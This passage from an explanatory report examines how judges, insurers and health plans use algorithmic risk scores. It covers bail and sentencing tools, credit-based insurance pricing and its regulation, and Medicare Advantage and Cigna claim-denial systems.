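Black defendants benefited less from the recommendation than white defendants with identical scores, mainly because judges who saw more Black defendants were less likely to follow it. Albright suggests that these judges expected less political cover from following it. A uniform rule therefore widened a racial gap because of how judges used it, even though the scoring did not change.

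### Sentencing in Virginia

Bail judges are supposed to consider only whether a defendant will return to court and whether they will commit a crime if released. Sentencing judges also have to weigh blame, which gives them more reasons to disagree with a forecast. The most detailed evidence of how they respond to forecasts comes from Virginia. In the early 2000s, its courts began using two risk scores within the state's sentencing guidelines, one for people convicted of nonviolent felonies and one for people convicted of sex offenses. Judges kept the final decision in both.

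Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, measured the scores' influence by comparing people just above and below the cutoffs where the recommendation changed. They then compared sentences before and after the scores were introduced, using defendants ineligible for scoring as a control group.

| | Nonviolent felonies | Sex offenses |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep low-risk people out of jail and prison | Allow longer sentences for high-risk people |
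| Effect at the cutoff | People just inside the low-risk group were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter | People just inside the higher-risk group were 6 points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were 34% longer |
| Overall effect on punishment | No change | Fewer people incarcerated and shorter sentences |

The scores clearly affected people near a cutoff. But judges diverted fewer than half of the nonviolent defendants whom the tool recommended for diversion, and they offset lighter sentences for low-risk people with heavier ones for high-risk people. If the score had helped judges identify the more dangerous defendants, this change in sentencing should have reduced crime. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. They also found that judges appeared to use the score less over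 time, which they take as a sign that judges did not find it useful. The published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), also reports no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration.

Stevenson and Doleac considered three explanations for why crime did not fall. The data did not support one of them, that prison made high-risk people more likely to reoffend and so cancelled out the benefit of confining them. People just above the cutoff were more likely to be locked up, and incarceration reduced their reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing.

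Another explanation was that the tool was poor. Stevenson and Doleac tried to build a better one, but even under ideal conditions theirs explained less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended. Both tools could still sort many defendants into groups with different rates of reoffending, but it is unclear how much of that a judge already knew from reading the file.

The best-supported explanation was that judges had other aims. Age is among the strongest predictors of crime, so young defendants tend to get high scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. Introducing the score made young defendants 4 percentage points more likely to be locked up and lengthened their sentences by 12%, relative to older defendants. Stevenson and Doleac estimated by simulation that these increases would have been 15 percentage points and 53% if judges had followed every recommendation.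 An analyst who counts only later offenses would record each lenient sentence for a high-risk 19-year-old as a mistake, even if the judge forecast the risk correctly and decided that youth mattered more.

Virginia's Sentencing Commission designed its sex-offense risk score so that it could only authorize longer sentences, yet sentences for these offenses became shorter on average. A low score may have protected judges from blame for being lenient with people they would otherwise have feared to release, much as Kentucky's recommendation seems to have done. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they face worse consequences when someone they release commits a new crime than when they imprison someone needlessly.

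Black defendants had higher risk scores on average, but Stevenson and Doleac found no change in racial disparities statewide. Disparities did grow in the courts that responded most to the tool.

### A randomized trial of the Public Safety Assessment

Studies that compare periods or cutoffs always leave some doubt about what else differed. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran the first field trial that randomly determined whether a judge saw a risk score. (Wisconsin's highest court had already allowed sentencing judges to consult COMPAS risk scores in *State v. Loomis* in 2016.) In an early analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) observe that research had concentrated on whether algorithms were biased and had overlooked whether they help people make better decisions.

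Random assignment also helps with a problem that affects all research on bail. Nobody can see whether a jailed defendant would have committed a crime if released. Suppose that judges see the score in 100 cases and not in another 100, and that each group contains 30 people who would reoffend if freed. Researchers don't know that number, but random assignment should make it about the same in both groups. If 12 people reoffend after release in the first group and 15 in the second, judges with the score must have detained about three more future offenders. The same reasoning applies to people who would not have reoffended, so researchers can estimate how the score changed both the number of reoffenders released and the number of people detained needlessly, without knowing what any particular defendant would have done.

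*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk tools, summarizes Ben-Michael and colleagues' 2025 analysis of a trial covering 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the Public Safety Assessment followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but their false alarms and missed reoffenders did not differ significantly from those of judges who did not see it. The result was the same for men and women and across racial groups.

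The comparison group suggests that judges would have made many of the same decisions without the tool, so the 70% figure alone does not show that they were deferring to it.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also compared judges working alone with the tool's recommendations alone. The tool made more errors overall and more false alarms, and its recommendations would have imposed cash bail unnecessarily on more people. The meta-analyses that favor statistical prediction average over many tools and tasks, so this result is consistent with them, but it shows that a court cannot assume the general advantage holds for its own tool, thresholds and judges.

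Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and that existing studies show no sign of over-reliance. They cite Virginia as evidence that the tools' influence fades rather than grows. In one laboratory experiment, algorithmic advice led participants to change their predictions in only 7% of cases. The trial and the Virginia results support this conclusion better than the early results from Kentucky, where a recommendation increased lenient bail by about half in the first two years of the law. Most of the studies also come from the United States and cover only a few tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call for more research on how overrides change over longer periods.

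### Overrides as a check and as a source of error

Overrides can be seen as protecting defendants from a crude formula, because a judge can take account of facts that the tool does not record and purposes it does not serve. They can also be seen as bringing back the inconsistency and prejudice that the formula was supposed to remove.

Part of the case for treating overrides as errors comes from how judges decide without a tool. In a 2018 study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm on bail cases and compared its forecasts with judges' decisions. Judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk of misconduct, mostly missed court dates, at nearly the same rate as defendants with a 48% risk. They were too lenient with high-risk people facing minor charges and too harsh with low-risk people facing serious ones. In simulations, releasing people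 by the algorithm's ranking could have cut misconduct by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the jail population by up to 41.9% without increasing misconduct. Rambachan later analyzed the same records with weaker assumptions about what judges wanted, and estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting risk.

Those simulations replace the judge with a machine, which courts have not done. The gains also depend on judges aiming only to prevent misconduct. That assumption is more reasonable for bail than for sentencing, but Stevenson and Doleac expect that reluctance to jail teenagers and young adults affects bail as well. If so, some of what looks like bad forecasting is leniency toward young defendants, which the law may or may not permit.

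Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) examined how often judges were right to override the algorithm, in effect applying Meehl's broken-leg test. The courts they studied assigned cases to judges at random, so differences between judges did not simply reflect different defendants. In the 2023 working version of the study, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

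The researchers then looked at facts in the case reports that the tool did not use. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the more successful judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which did little to predict misconduct. The more successful judges seem to have chosen more useful information, but this explanation is tentative because the study covered only 62 judges.

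Judges in Virginia added another source of error by treating white defendants with high scores more leniently than Black defendants with the same scores. Disagreement over how to treat young people can reflect a legitimate legal tradition, but nobody defends this racial disparity on those grounds.

The power to override therefore gives judges real control, but its value to defendants and the public depends on which judges use it. A rule against overrides would probably have improved most decisions in the courts that Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied, but in Dane County it would have led to more needless cash bail. A court can tell whether its judges' overrides help only if it records each override, the reason for it and the outcome. Kentucky's brief telephone explanations were of little use for this.

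Pretrial officers, who administer the tools, also override them. *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024), a study of these officers, describes personal, professional and organizational pressures that lead them to depart from the tools' recommendations. A study of judges alone can miss discretion that staff have already exercised.

### The reversal in bail reform

For much of the 2010s, reformers promoted risk scores as a replacement for money bail, under which people who can pay go home and people who can't stay in jail. The coalition behind this idea broke up around 2020. The Pretrial Justice Institute, which had been one of the tools' leading advocates, withdrew its support in February 2020 after concluding that tools built on records of unequal policing could not produce a fair system. Kentucky's experience also gave reason to doubt that jails would stay emptier, which weakened the argument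 for accepting some unfairness in the scores in return for fewer people in jail.

Governments were also reconsidering risk tools. In 2019 an Ohio Supreme Court task force recommended that every trial court use a validated tool, but the bail rule that took effect in 2020 did not require one. California had gone further in 2018, passing a law to replace money bail with risk assessment. The bail industry forced a referendum before the law took effect, some civil rights groups joined the opposition, and voters rejected the law in November 2020.

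These reversals caused little disruption in the courts because California and Ohio had not yet made the tools compulsory, and judges everywhere still set bail themselves. Judges' refusal to rely on the tools frustrated reformers, but it also preserved the courts' ability to work without them.

Oklahoma went against this retreat in 2026, when lawmakers passed Senate Bill 1618, the Public Protection Act, which makes risk assessment part of pretrial decisions across the state. The version first introduced would have bound judges far more tightly than Kentucky's law. According to the text published by the Oklahoma Legislature, judges would have had to set bail or release conditions consistent with the risk rating unless the state showed by "clear and convincing evidence" that a departure was necessary to secure the defendant's return to court, protect other people or comply with a statute. A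 judge who departed from the recommendation would have had to state the specific facts, the evidence and the reasons, on the record or in writing.

Such a duty creates the record a court needs to learn whether its overrides are any good. It also makes each override more work and easier to criticize, which would push judges toward the recommendation if Albright's model is right. Stevenson and Doleac argued that a risk score is unlikely to bring reform unless judges face a meaningful penalty for ignoring it. But such a penalty would increase the harm from a tool that is too harsh, as the one in Dane County seems to have been.

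The bill changed considerably on its way through the legislature. The action history on FastDemocracy (2026), a bill-tracking service, lists committee substitutes in both chambers and another substitute on the House floor. The House passed the bill 62 to 23 on May 4, the Senate accepted the House's changes 40 to 7 on May 14, and the governor approved the bill on May 21. The Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Public Protection Act Signed into Law* (2026) describes a duty to consider risk assessments when setting release conditions, but mentions neither a presumption in favor of the score nor a duty to explain departures from it. Right on Crime, a conservative advocacy group, writes that judges "retain full discretion over release decisions".

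Those accounts suggest that lawmakers softened the original proposal and that the final law leaves Oklahoma's judges about as free as Kentucky's were. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires public reports on pretrial outcomes and reoffending, which should let lawmakers see whether judges' decisions change and whether any change lasts.

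## How insurers came to price by personal score

Insurers, unlike judges, can lose business by ignoring a useful risk score, because a rival that uses it can attract the customers who are cheapest to insure. Competition can therefore push a whole industry to adopt a tool that no company can safely drop on its own, even if customers as a group gain little. The clearest example is the use of credit histories to price car and home insurance in the United States.

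### A worked example of forced adoption

Suppose two insurers share a market in which half the customers cost 400 each a year in claims and the other half cost 800. Neither insurer can tell the two groups apart, so both charge everyone 600 and break even, leaving other expenses aside. Then one insurer obtains a score that separates the groups, and offers the low-cost customers a price of 500 and the high-cost customers a price of 800. The high-cost customers buy from its rival at 600.

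| | No score | One insurer has the score | Both have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price for the cheaper half | 600 | 500 | 400 |
| Price for the costlier half | 600 | 600 | 800 |
| First insurer's profit per customer | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Rival's profit per customer | 0 | −200 | 0 |
| Average claims per customer | 600 | 600 | 600 |

The rival loses 200 on each remaining customer. It could stop the losses by charging 800, but it would then serve only the costlier half of the market. It needs the score too if it is to win back the cheaper half, and once both insurers have it, competition pushes prices toward 400 and 800. Total claims have not changed, but the cheaper half now pay 200 less than they did at the start and the costlier half pay 200 more.

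Insurance executives call this process cream skimming. In *Cream Skimming*, Cather (2018) models it and argues that it explains why insurers copy a successful pricing method so quickly.

Scores also cost money. If this one costs 10 per customer, insurers spend an average of 610 per customer to cover the same claims. An insurer that stopped buying it would save 10 per customer but lose the half of its customers who are cheaper to insure to a rival charging them 410. Wykle (2023), in *Notes on Risk Classification*, a working paper for actuaries, argues that credit scoring in car insurance has reached this point. Nearly every company uses it, so it gives none of them an advantage, and it does nothing to reduce accidents. In Wykle's view, the only net winners are the firms that sell credit data.

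An insurer might keep all the staff and records it needs to set prices without the score and still be locked in because it cannot drop the score alone. A law that binds every insurer at once can remove the pressure to keep using the score.

### Life tables and race

Insurers priced by group long before they used credit histories. Edmond Halley published a table of death rates by age in 1693, and in 1762 the Equitable in London began to base life insurance premiums on the customer's age.

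In 1881 Prudential, which sold small policies to working-class American families, cut the benefits on Black adults' policies by a third without cutting their premiums. It justified the change by pointing to the higher death rate among Black Americans. Massachusetts banned such differences in 1884, and several other northern states followed over the next decade or so. Some insurers responded by discouraging their agents from selling to Black customers. Elsewhere, insurers kept pricing by race well into the twentieth century. According to the R Street Institute's *Why ‘big data’ will force insurance companies to think hard about race*, race was also, to varying degrees, a factor in health, car and home insurance.

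Under the state laws, a real statistical difference was not enough to justify a difference in price. The insurers' response also exposed a weakness in price rules, since a company forbidden to charge a group more may try to avoid serving it. Wykle describes the same behavior today in states that restrict pricing by location, where insurers can advertise less and appoint fewer agents in costly areas.

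### The credit-based insurance score

A credit-based insurance score is a number calculated from someone's credit history to predict their insurance claims. *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007), a Federal Trade Commission report to Congress, traces the modern version to Fair Isaac, which already produced credit scores for lenders. Fair Isaac introduced a score for home insurance in 1993 and one for car insurance in 1995. A competitor, ChoicePoint, released its own at about the same time.

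To build a score, developers take a large set of past policies and look up each customer's credit record from the start of the policy period. They then look for features of the record that are associated with higher losses during that period, typically late payments, bankruptcies, balances close to the credit limit, recent applications for credit, the age of the accounts and the types of loan. Many developers predict the loss ratio, which is claims paid divided by premiums received. Premiums already reflect age and driving record, so a high loss ratio suggests risk that the older factors missed.

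In the early 1990s, Progressive moved into the market for lower-risk drivers, used its prediction methods to find people other insurers were overcharging, and offered them lower prices. Its rivals responded by improving their own methods, often with credit scores. By the time of the FTC's report, the fifteen largest car insurers, which held 72% of the market in 2005, all used credit scores. An industry speaker quoted by Canadian Underwriter linked Progressive's rapid growth to its aggressive use of credit scoring.

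This history fits the worked example well, but competition was only one cause. Better statistical methods and combined company databases also made scores easier to build during the same years. Insurers with about half the market share bought their scores from outside developers, mainly ChoicePoint and Fair Isaac, so many companies came to depend on the same few formulas.

### What the FTC found on prediction and race

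Congress ordered the FTC's study in 2003. The agency analyzed car insurance policies from 2000 and 2001, supplied by five companies with 27% of the market, and sorted customers into ten equal groups by score. For damage to other people's property, insurers paid out nearly twice as much on the lowest-scoring tenth as on the highest. After the researchers allowed for age, driving history and other standard factors, the ratio was still 1.7. The gap arose mostly because low scorers filed more claims, rather than larger ones.

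The score still predicted individual claims poorly. Customers in the lowest tenth filed 12 collision claims a year for every 100 insured cars, so the vast majority filed none. An insurer can make money from a score like this because it only needs to be right about a group's average. But a careful driver with bad credit pays the group's price.

The scores also differed by race. Among Black customers, 26% were in the lowest-scoring tenth and 3% in the highest. Among Hispanic customers, the figures were 19% and 5%. Adding the score to a pricing model raised the average predicted claims of Black customers by 10% and of Hispanic customers by 4.2%, and lowered those of white customers by 1.6% and of Asian customers by 4.9%.

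The FTC then tested whether the score predicted claims only because it stood in for race. The score remained a strong predictor after the FTC controlled for race, ethnicity and neighborhood income, and it also predicted claims strongly within each racial group. These controls reduced the increase for Black customers from 10% to 8.9%, so the FTC attributed about 1.1 percentage points of the increase to the score acting as a proxy for race. The equivalent figure for Hispanic customers was 0.7 points.

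By this test, the score is mostly not a proxy for race. But Black customers on average face the whole 10% increase, not just the part attributed to the proxy effect. The FTC also tried and failed to build a score that predicted well with smaller racial gaps.

One of the five commissioners rejected the study. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour*, Harbour (2007) objected that the insurers had volunteered the data, that the agency could not verify them, and that it had the legal power to demand better. She also objected that the analysis left out the premiums individual customers had actually paid. The FTC used predicted claims instead, because insurers had probably set most of those premiums without scores. Harbour accepted that the scores might predict risk but thought the proxy effect could be larger than reported. The FTC majority replied that the reliability of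 the data mattered, not how the agency had obtained them. For its planned study of home insurance, however, the FTC authorized compulsory orders to the nine largest insurers.

The main finding on prediction is fairly secure, because earlier studies found the same thing in other data. The estimated size of the proxy effect depends much more on the five companies' sample.

### Do accurate prices widen cover?

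Insurers argue that accurate prices let them accept people they would otherwise turn away. A company that can't tell how risky an applicant is may refuse to cover them, but with a good estimate it can offer a policy at a high price. Several insurers, including The Hartford and MetLife, told the FTC that scores had allowed them to cover riskier customers and that automated scoring made policies cheaper to issue. The FTC found both claims plausible but received no data to measure either.

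The indirect evidence does not support the argument that scoring widened cover. If it had, fewer drivers should have needed the insurance programs that states run for people whom private companies reject. Between 1996 and 2003, the share of drivers in these programs changed in nearly the same way in states that allowed scoring and states that did not. Over the same years, claims involving uninsured drivers rose relative to injury claims in states that allowed scoring, and fell slightly in those that did not. That could mean that higher prices had led some people with low scores to go without insurance, but the FTC warned against relying on this comparison. Only four states barred scoring, and most of the change came before scores had affected most people's premiums.

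Economists also expect accurate prices to reduce adverse selection, in which customers know their own risk better than the insurer does, so a single price attracts the risky and drives away the safe. Wykle doubts that this matters much for car and home insurance, since few drivers can judge their own risk and the law or a lender often requires people to buy insurance anyway.

Some adverse selection may even be useful, according to the University of Kent's *Why insurance works better with some adverse selection*. Suppose the earlier example has 100 customers who cost 400 and 100 who cost 800, and half of each group buys insurance when everyone pays their own expected cost. Insurers then cover 60,000 of expected losses. Now suppose a single price leaves 25 buyers in the cheaper group and 70 in the costlier one. That price would have to be about 695 to cover their expected losses. Fewer people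 have insurance, 95 instead of 100, but the expected losses covered rise to 66,000. Less accurate prices can therefore sometimes leave more of a society's losses insured, but this depends on how strongly people respond to prices, so not every limit on pricing by risk will necessarily help.

### What customers can see and change

Some pricing factors reward people for reducing danger. A driver who avoids accidents pays less, and so may a homeowner who installs a fire alarm. Credit scoring gives no such incentive, because paying off a credit card does not make anyone drive more safely. Usage-based insurance rewards careful driving, but drivers must accept constant monitoring of how they drive. Cather reports that insurers have copied each other in adopting usage-based insurance, much as they did with credit scores.

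Customers also found it hard to learn how their credit affected the price, because most insurers kept their formulas secret to protect a competitive advantage. Where a state required publication, companies generally used a different formula there so that competitors could not copy the one they used elsewhere. Credit records can contain errors, and a good driver's credit can suffer after an illness or a lost job.

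Nobody has fully explained why credit predicts claims. Cautious people may be careful with both money and cars, or people short of money may neglect repairs. The FTC tested the second idea by comparing older and newer cars. It found a strong link between credit and claims for both, so maintenance could not be the main cause. The Consumer Federation of America (2007) and other critics objected that, if insurers need not explain why a trait predicts claims, they could price by hair color.

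*Pricing Protection* (Blonz, Hossain and colleagues, 2026), a study of home insurance, found that ZIP codes with lower average credit scores had more frequent but smaller claims. People without savings may have to claim for damage that wealthier neighbors would pay for themselves. If so, the score partly predicts how much someone will need the insurance. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from ZIP code averages.

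Lawmakers objected more to the results of scoring than to the mathematics. In *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (2019), the sociologist Barbara Kiviat found that they resisted when scores penalized people who had done nothing wrong. According to The Society Pages, some sought exceptions for "extraordinary life circumstances", such as the death of a spouse or child. In a later national survey by Kiviat, *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?*, Americans drew strong moral distinctions between kinds of data even after learning that every kind predicted claims.

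### State limits and Washington's failed ban

By June 2006, 48 states had regulated insurers' use of credit information. Most followed a model law that forbids insurers from refusing someone or raising a price solely because of credit. It also requires them to explain decisions based on credit and to recalculate a price after a credit record is corrected. These rules gave customers some ability to challenge mistakes but let insurers keep using credit information. A few states went further. The table combines the FTC's account of car insurance rules in 2006 with Blonz and colleagues' account of home insurance bans.

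| State | Limit on credit information |
|---|---|
| California, Massachusetts | Barred for both car and home insurance |
| Hawaii | Barred for car insurance |
| Maryland | Barred for home insurance and for existing car insurance customers |
| Oregon | Insurers may not use it to cancel, refuse to renew or raise an existing customer's price |

New Jersey effectively banned credit scoring in car insurance but later allowed it. The R Street Institute's *Incoming insurance commissioner endorses premium-raising reforms* (2026), an opinion article against bans, also lists Michigan among the states with a ban.

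Washington's insurance commissioner, Mike Kreidler, tried to add his state to the list. State of Reform reports that he backed a bill in 2021, but it stalled after passing a Senate committee. Kreidler issued an emergency rule, effective that June, which banned credit-based pricing for car, home and renters' insurance. He argued that the pandemic and the payment relief Congress granted borrowers had made credit records unreliable. In October a judge struck down the rule because he had not justified treating the matter as an emergency.

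Kreidler adopted a new version of the rule through the normal procedure in February 2022, but legal proceedings kept it from taking effect. Judge Indu Thomas ruled that he had followed the correct procedure, and found credible information in the record that credit scoring was discriminatory (Insurance Journal, 2022). She still struck down the rule because a specific state law allowed scoring and the commissioner had no authority to override it. In August, Kreidler agreed not to appeal (Washington State Office of the Insurance Commissioner, 2022).

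The legislature could have changed the law, but a ban on scores raises prices for some customers and lowers them for others. The FTC had estimated that adding scores to car insurance prices would lower them for 59% of customers. Once a score has lowered prices for many voters, they see its removal as a price increase. In the Washington Senate Democrats' *Court ruling reaffirms use of credit scores in insurance rates* (2022), the Democratic chair of the committee responsible for insurance welcomed the ruling on behalf of people whose premiums the ban had raised.

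Blonz and colleagues used the brief ban to measure how credit scoring affects home insurance prices. They followed the same mortgages from one policy renewal to the next, so a home's condition or an owner's past claims could not easily explain the change. Under the ban, homeowners with the lowest scores saw their annual premiums fall by about $175 relative to those in the middle of the credit range, while premiums for those with the highest scores rose by about $100. This removed roughly 70% of the price gap between low and high scorers, but by September 2022 the gap had returned to its earlier size.

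The longer-lasting bans in California, Massachusetts and Maryland had a similar effect. For similar coverage and disaster risk, homeowners in those three states with the lowest scores paid about $170 a year more than those with the highest between 2015 and 2024, compared with about $380 more in other states. Some of the $170 gap may reflect past claims, which insurers can still use.

Opponents of Washington's ban had warned of much larger increases. R Street's article quotes an insurance agency's forecast that premiums could rise by up to 60% at some companies. An industry critique, *The impact of the credit-based insurance score ban in Washington*, also described a shrinking choice of policies. Blonz and colleagues found no clear change in the amount of coverage people bought or in their deductibles, the part of a loss they pay themselves. Their data cover people who already had mortgages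 and insurance, so the findings are weaker evidence on whether new applicants struggled to find an insurer.

### Regulation up to 2026

A 2021 Colorado law lets insurers use outside data such as credit histories, but forbids uses that unfairly discriminate by race and other protected traits, and requires companies to test for this. The state's insurance division first set rules for how life insurers must govern their models, and extended them to car and health insurers in 2025. In a 2023 draft on testing, the division proposed that life insurers estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses, and investigate further if approval rates or prices differed between racial groups by more than a set margin.

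This approach makes the company that holds the data responsible for looking for racial gaps, which could avoid the problem Harbour identified in the FTC's study. But a test cannot determine how large a gap is acceptable when the score also predicts claims.

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, whose members are the state regulators, adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, and about half the states had issued a version by 2025. The bulletin states that existing law applies to decisions made with AI, including health insurers' decisions about care. It calls for insurers to keep a written program for managing and testing their systems, including those they buy from vendors. Regulators can demand the records. The bulletin helps them see how companies use scores, but it does not ban the use of any particular data.

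In August 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren and other senators wrote to six insurers to challenge their use of credit-based scores (Finkelstein, *Insurers under fire for using credit scores to set rates*, 2026). Democrats in both chambers were also seeking data on how home insurers set their prices (Davidson, *Dems cite climate concerns to probe insurers’ use of credit scores*, 2026). The next month, California's insurance commissioner proposed to stop car insurers from using marital status to set rates (Insurance Journal, *California Insurance Commissioner Proposes End to Marital Status Use in Auto Rates*, 2026).

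Georgia may be the next state to consider a ban. When the FTC surveyed state laws in 2006, Georgia's only restriction was that insurers could not rely on credit alone. Keisha Waites, elected insurance commissioner in November 2026, wants to stop insurers from using credit scores or ZIP codes at all. She plans to ask the legislature for the change, an approach that failed in Washington.

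## Algorithms that decide what care a health insurer pays for

Car and home insurers use scores to set a price before anything goes wrong. Health insurers also use algorithms after a customer falls ill, when deciding whether to pay for care. Many states require a doctor employed by the insurer to review a claim before the company refuses it on medical grounds. Medicare, the federal program mainly for people aged 65 and over, has a similar rule. A person therefore signs each of these refusals. But unlike a judge, who can ignore a risk score without being fired, an insurer's reviewers may have targets to meet or only seconds to spend on each case.

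Much of the evidence comes from Medicare Advantage, the privately run Medicare plans that now cover more than half of the people in Medicare. The government pays insurers a set amount per member, so they gain when they spend less on care. Insurers often require prior authorization, meaning they must approve a treatment before the patient receives it. They deny it unusually often for post-acute care, the nursing and rehabilitation that some patients need after leaving hospital.

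### From an estimated stay to a target

NaviHealth manages post-acute care for several insurers. It began working for UnitedHealthcare, the largest of them, in 2019, and UnitedHealthcare's parent company, UnitedHealth Group, bought it in 2020. NaviHealth's nH Predict software estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing facility. UnitedHealth Group's court filing *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes how staff use the software.

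1. The software compares a new patient with similar past patients. It estimates the length of stay, the likely recovery, the amount of therapy and the help the patient will need afterwards.
2. A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, uses the report to plan the patient's discharge and to help choose dates for reviewing whether the patient still needs the facility.
3. At each review, the coordinator collects the facility's records and either approves a longer stay or refers the case to a medical director, who is a doctor.
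4. Only the medical director can refuse further coverage.

About 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors work for naviHealth. According to UnitedHealth Group, the directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and do not rely on nH Predict. Even if this is true, the tool's estimate influences when someone asks whether a patient should leave.

Like Daniel's parole score, the estimate describes a group of similar people. If five similar patients stayed 10, 12, 15, 20 and 26 days, their average stay would be 16.6 days, but two of them needed well over that. Ross and Herman, reporters at the health news outlet STAT, described a patient for whom nH Predict had estimated exactly 16.6 days. Two days before her insurer refused further payment, a naviHealth medical director cited the estimate in arguing that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. The case shows a naviHealth doctor using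 the estimate as a reason to end coverage, but it does not disprove UnitedHealth's account of its own plans, because the patient's insurer was another naviHealth client, Security Health Plan.

STAT also obtained internal documents that set targets for staff. According to Ars Technica's summary, naviHealth told case managers in 2022 to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the projected length, and in 2023 it narrowed the margin to 1%. For a projected stay of 16.6 days, the margin shrank from about half a day to about four hours. Case managers who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal. One told STAT that the company had fired her for missing the target and for falling behind on paperwork.

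STAT's *Denied by AI* describes the 1% figure as an overall target, so a long stay could offset a short one, and a case manager who kept one patient longer would have to move others out sooner. Such a target also makes errors in the estimate hard to notice. If staff make stays match the projection, the software's forecast will look correct on average, even if many patients left too early.

These reports are based on company documents and interviews with staff, and no court has tested them. In *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* (KFF Health News), a naviHealth spokesperson said the predictions "are estimates only" and do not decide coverage. The lawsuits add little independent support on this point. A *Complaint* (2023) against Humana, another naviHealth client, repeats the allegation about the 1% target but cites STAT as its source.

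### What the Senate figures show

The strongest evidence on denials comes from the insurers' own records. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, draws on more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna. UnitedHealthcare refused 8.7% of requests for post-acute care in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022. Its refusal rate for all kinds of care rose only from 7.3% to 7.6% over the same period, and regulators collected only this overall rate.

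The table shows the share of requests that each insurer initially refused in 2019 and 2022.

| | Nursing facility | Rehabilitation hospital | Long-term hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare | 1.4% → 12.6% | 43.6% → 71.4% | 53.7% → 83.7% |
| Humana | 7.1% → 6.3% | 55.4% → 51.3% | 57.3% → 61.4% |
| CVS | 18.8% → 19.7% | 39.3% → 48.1% | 61.7% → 72.5% |

UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for nursing facilities rose ninefold as naviHealth took over more of its post-acute reviews, but the figures do not show that nH Predict caused the rise. Refusals also rose sharply for rehabilitation and long-term hospitals, where UnitedHealth says naviHealth does not use the tool. Humana's refusal rate for nursing facilities fell slightly, even though it had worked with naviHealth since 2017. The figures cover requests for admission, whereas the accusations about nH Predict mostly concern decisions to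 end a stay.

The company's documents leave some doubt about whether nH Predict was used in admission decisions. A January 2022 presentation described coordinators using the tool "to determine optimal" placement while a patient was still in hospital. UnitedHealthcare told the Senate subcommittee that the document was wrong if it meant that the tool decided admissions. UnitedHealth later stated in a court filing that coordinators had not used the tool for any part of prior authorization since May 2023, which suggests they used it for some part before then.

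Another UnitedHealthcare tool sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that needed review. In early tests, staff handled cases faster and refused more of them. According to the minutes of an internal committee, the extra refusals were due to evidence that the first reviewers had missed. That may be right, but the minutes don't rule out that reviewers looked less hard for reasons to approve a request once the software had marked it as doubtful.

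CVS's records show that the choice of threshold can determine whether a model saves or loses money. The company tested one model for approving inpatient requests at two thresholds. The one that maximized savings produced a net gain of about $3.6 million on Medicare Advantage requests, while the one that maximized automatic approvals produced a net loss of more than $400,000, because it approved too many requests that CVS thought should be refused. CVS called these approvals mistakes. In 2022 it estimated that automating approvals of inpatient stays could save at most $13.3 million in administrative costs across its business, compared with $2.5 billion in medical costs from refusing stays. CVS therefore had a much stronger financial reason to look for requests to refuse than for requests to approve quickly.

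An insurer can refuse more care without using an algorithm. Humana's refusal rate for long-term hospitals rose from 39.9% in 2020 to 61.4% in 2022, after training sessions that stressed the cost of these hospitals and how to explain refusals. The 2020 rate was unusually low, partly because of pandemic waivers. The subcommittee could not determine how much Humana used predictive software.

### PxDx and the 1.2-second review

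Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", is a list of tests and treatments, each matched with the conditions for which Cigna will cover it. It does not predict anything. After a patient has a test, the doctor's office sends the bill. If the diagnosis on the bill is on the list for that test, Cigna pays. If it isn't, the software marks the bill for refusal and places it in a batch, which a Cigna doctor signs electronically.

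In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The report drew on internal records and interviews with former employees. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in two months. Former employees said that the doctors did not open patients' files, and one doctor described processing 50 claims in ten seconds.

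Alan Muney, a doctor who helped create PxDx, told ProPublica that it made small claims cheap to refuse. An ordinary refusal could cost a few hundred dollars because a nurse and then a doctor had to review the claim, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims without reviewing them. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to PxDx. It expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim, which is probably less than an individual review would have cost.

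Muney argued that the system stopped payment only for unneeded or harmful care, which Cigna had a right to refuse. But a list of diagnoses cannot include every good reason for ordering a test. One patient had a $350 blood test because his doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed it, but Cigna still refused to pay. On appeal, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient had no record of a deficiency before the test. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test.

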